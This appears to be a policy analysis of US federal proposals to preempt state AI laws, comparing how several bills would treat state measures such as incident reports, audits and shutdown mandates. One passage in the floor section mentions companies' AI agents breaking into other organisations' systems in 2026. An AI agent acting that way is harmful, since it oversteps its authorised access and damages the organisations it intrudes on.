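The White House's legislative framework of 20 March 2026 asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Because the framework is a recommendation, not a bill, it is unclear exactly which laws it would displace. Broadband Breakfast reports that Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, welcomed the framework's urgency but warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenge. The privacy group EPIC called the framework "light on protection".

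In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the bill would override some state laws, but Anthropic called the wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released the first legislative text for a federal AI framework, according to MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026). Her proposal covers consumer safety, children, platform liability and intellectual property. It is unclear whether the Senate has acted on it.

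### Six state measures under three texts

The table shows how the June draft, the July bill and Trahan's outline would apply to six measures that states have adopted or might adopt. The last column assumes that her revised bill keeps the July bill's three subjects and savings clauses.

| State measure | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Trahan's floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident reports | Displaced at least in part | Probably displaced | Probably displaced as they stand |
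| Illinois audits | Displaced | Probably displaced | Unclear |
| AB 2013 training data summaries | Probably displaced | Survive | Survive |
| Shutdown mandate | Partly displaced | Not expressly displaced | Probably survives |
| Nuisance suit | Survives, though some orders might not | Survives, though some orders might not | Survives, with less doubt about orders |
| Purchasing terms | Probably survive | Survive | Survive |

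Under the June draft, California could argue that an incident report about a model already on the market concerns deployment. That argument would not protect the reporting requirement from preemption for models still in training. If federal law set only a minimum standard, California's requirement looks weaker than the one in the July bill, which sets a deadline of 72 hours rather than California's 15 days and covers any loss of control, even if nobody is hurt. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline that its experts proposed, it would be more protective than the federal deadline and should stand.

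Illinois law and the July bill impose very similar audit duties, but on different companies. A company with $2 billion in revenue and modest AI spending would need an audit only under Illinois law. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending would need one only under the federal bill. Neither is more protective in every case, so a court would first have to decide what to compare.

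California's AB 2013 requires training data summaries, which deal largely with issues like copyright and personal information. The FRONTIER Act covers training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk, so it does not cover the California law. This is the clearest practical difference between the June and July texts.

The June draft would preempt a state requirement to build a shutdown mechanism into a model before release, because that would regulate development. A state order to stop serving a released model would probably survive as a rule on deployment. The FRONTIER Act's list does not mention shutdown, although a state could not require outside auditors to certify that the mechanism worked.

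Developers could also challenge a state shutdown order by pointing to Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order lasts up to 45 days, and a final order lasts 90 days and can be renewed. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, and can ask for a hearing. A developer could argue that a state order without these steps would obstruct the federal scheme. The state could answer that the bill makes Section 8 the exclusive route only for federal officials, including the President, and that Congress listed the state powers it was removing. This answer is strong if the state is defending a general duty to have a shutdown mechanism, but weaker if California shuts down a model that the Secretary has just examined and decided to leave running.

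**Nuisance suits.** All three texts preserve general law, but the FRONTIER Act also bars any state "order" that imposes new obligations on disclosure, auditing or reporting. California wants a court to order OpenAI to secure its test environments, which falls outside those subjects. Florida's request that OpenAI get outside approval for every new model falls under auditing. Florida could argue that its consumer protection law does not target AI developers, but an order directed at OpenAI would.

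The FRONTIER Act expressly preserves state rules on buying AI. The published summary of the June draft does not mention purchasing, but a state could rely on the market participant doctrine to set terms for the products it buys.

The FRONTIER Act would leave parts of the state frontier laws in force. For example, it does not list whistleblower protection among the subjects it preempts, so the California and Illinois rules against retaliation should stand. It would also preempt only part of the Utah bill that Fiefia plans to reintroduce. Section 9 would bar the bill's requirements for a public safety plan and incident reports, but the savings clause for minors should protect its requirement for a child safety plan.

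### The case for a ceiling

Obernolte and several co-sponsors want one national standard for model development. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that fifty different laws would help China without doing much for consumers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). CCIA, which represents large technology companies, also wants a consistent national standard. President Trump has called for a single federal standard as well (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026).

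The best argument for a ceiling is that federal officials could oversee developers better than states can. Bullock makes much of this argument, although he opposes the June draft. He points out that xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. Illinois lets developers choose and pay their auditors, and he fears they will choose the least demanding. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for frameworks and license the auditors. Separate state audits would then add cost and perhaps little safety.

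A ceiling can also let states share in enforcement. Under both House texts, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) described the June version as a single standard with several enforcers, so that a passive federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

The economic evidence is less convincing. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he attributes to faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on CCIA's assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence about the effects of three laws that apply to a handful of developers.

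Schruers gave a better example of a patchwork at a panel on 1 December, when he described state laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. Those requirements could conflict, but the FRONTIER Act preserves state laws on age verification, so it would leave any conflict in place.

### The case for a floor

Trahan's November outline and the Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, favour a federal floor. Their best argument is that AI changes faster than Congress legislates. For example, the companies' agents began breaking into other organisations' systems only in 2026, and California had proposals for stricter rules within months. Under a federal ceiling, California would have had to wait for Congress. Bullock's main objection to the June draft is similar. He worries less about its effect on current state laws than about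 its effect on the stricter ones that states might otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

A sunset would address this concern only partly. Fiefia told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the federal duties expire on the same date, a sunset also gives companies that dislike them a reason to delay, because they can wait for the duties to lapse.

A federal floor would leave the patchwork of state laws in place, as opponents say, because a state could still add its own audit or deadline. But the burden would become serious only if states' technical requirements contradicted each other.

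At the panel, Alan Butler of EPIC proposed something close to a floor. He wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. This would reduce the need for new state laws without forbidding them, but it requires Congress to pass stricter rules than it has so far agreed on.

### The case for no preemption clause

Others oppose preemption. In May, a coalition of advocacy groups urged Trahan to reject any deal that would preempt state AI laws, in a letter published by the Tech Oversight Project (2026). In June, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed the preemption in the Great American AI Act draft (Office of State Sen. Michael Moore, *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy*, 2026). Public Citizen also condemned the draft, arguing that it would leave oversight to a federal government that has repeatedly failed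 to pass meaningful protections (*Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, 2026).

The 203 legislators' best argument is that even a narrow clause would give companies new grounds to challenge state laws in court. They warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision" against state measures. The unclear wording of both House texts supports this argument. For example, a developer could use the word "incidents" to challenge a medical safety rule, and a small state might drop the rule instead of paying to defend it.

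Leaving out a preemption clause would not fully protect state laws, because courts can still find implied preemption. A developer could argue that stricter state duties upset a balance Congress had struck. A well-drafted federal floor, which sets minimum duties and lets states exceed them, would protect stricter state laws better than silence because it would show that Congress expected states to go further. States that want to keep legislating therefore have good reason to ask for an express savings clause that preserves stricter laws.

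Some of the disagreement could narrow. Fiefia, a Republican who signed the legislators' letter, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep deepfakes, fraud and children's safety for the states. Bullock calls giving up state frontier laws a reasonable compromise if the federal laws that replace them are equally broad and stronger. The FRONTIER Act would come much closer to that compromise if it displaced a state duty only for companies that owe a matching federal duty, and only once the federal duty has taken effect. Those changes would not satisfy people who expect states to need stricter rules later.

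### Prospects in December 2026

The FRONTIER Act was still in committee at the last update of LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and no later vote is known. The bill will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it first, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The House could pass a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place, without Republican votes. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and President Trump could veto the bill. Democrats alone will not have the two-thirds majority in each house needed to override a veto. A ceiling, which would block stricter state laws, could not pass the House without Democratic support.
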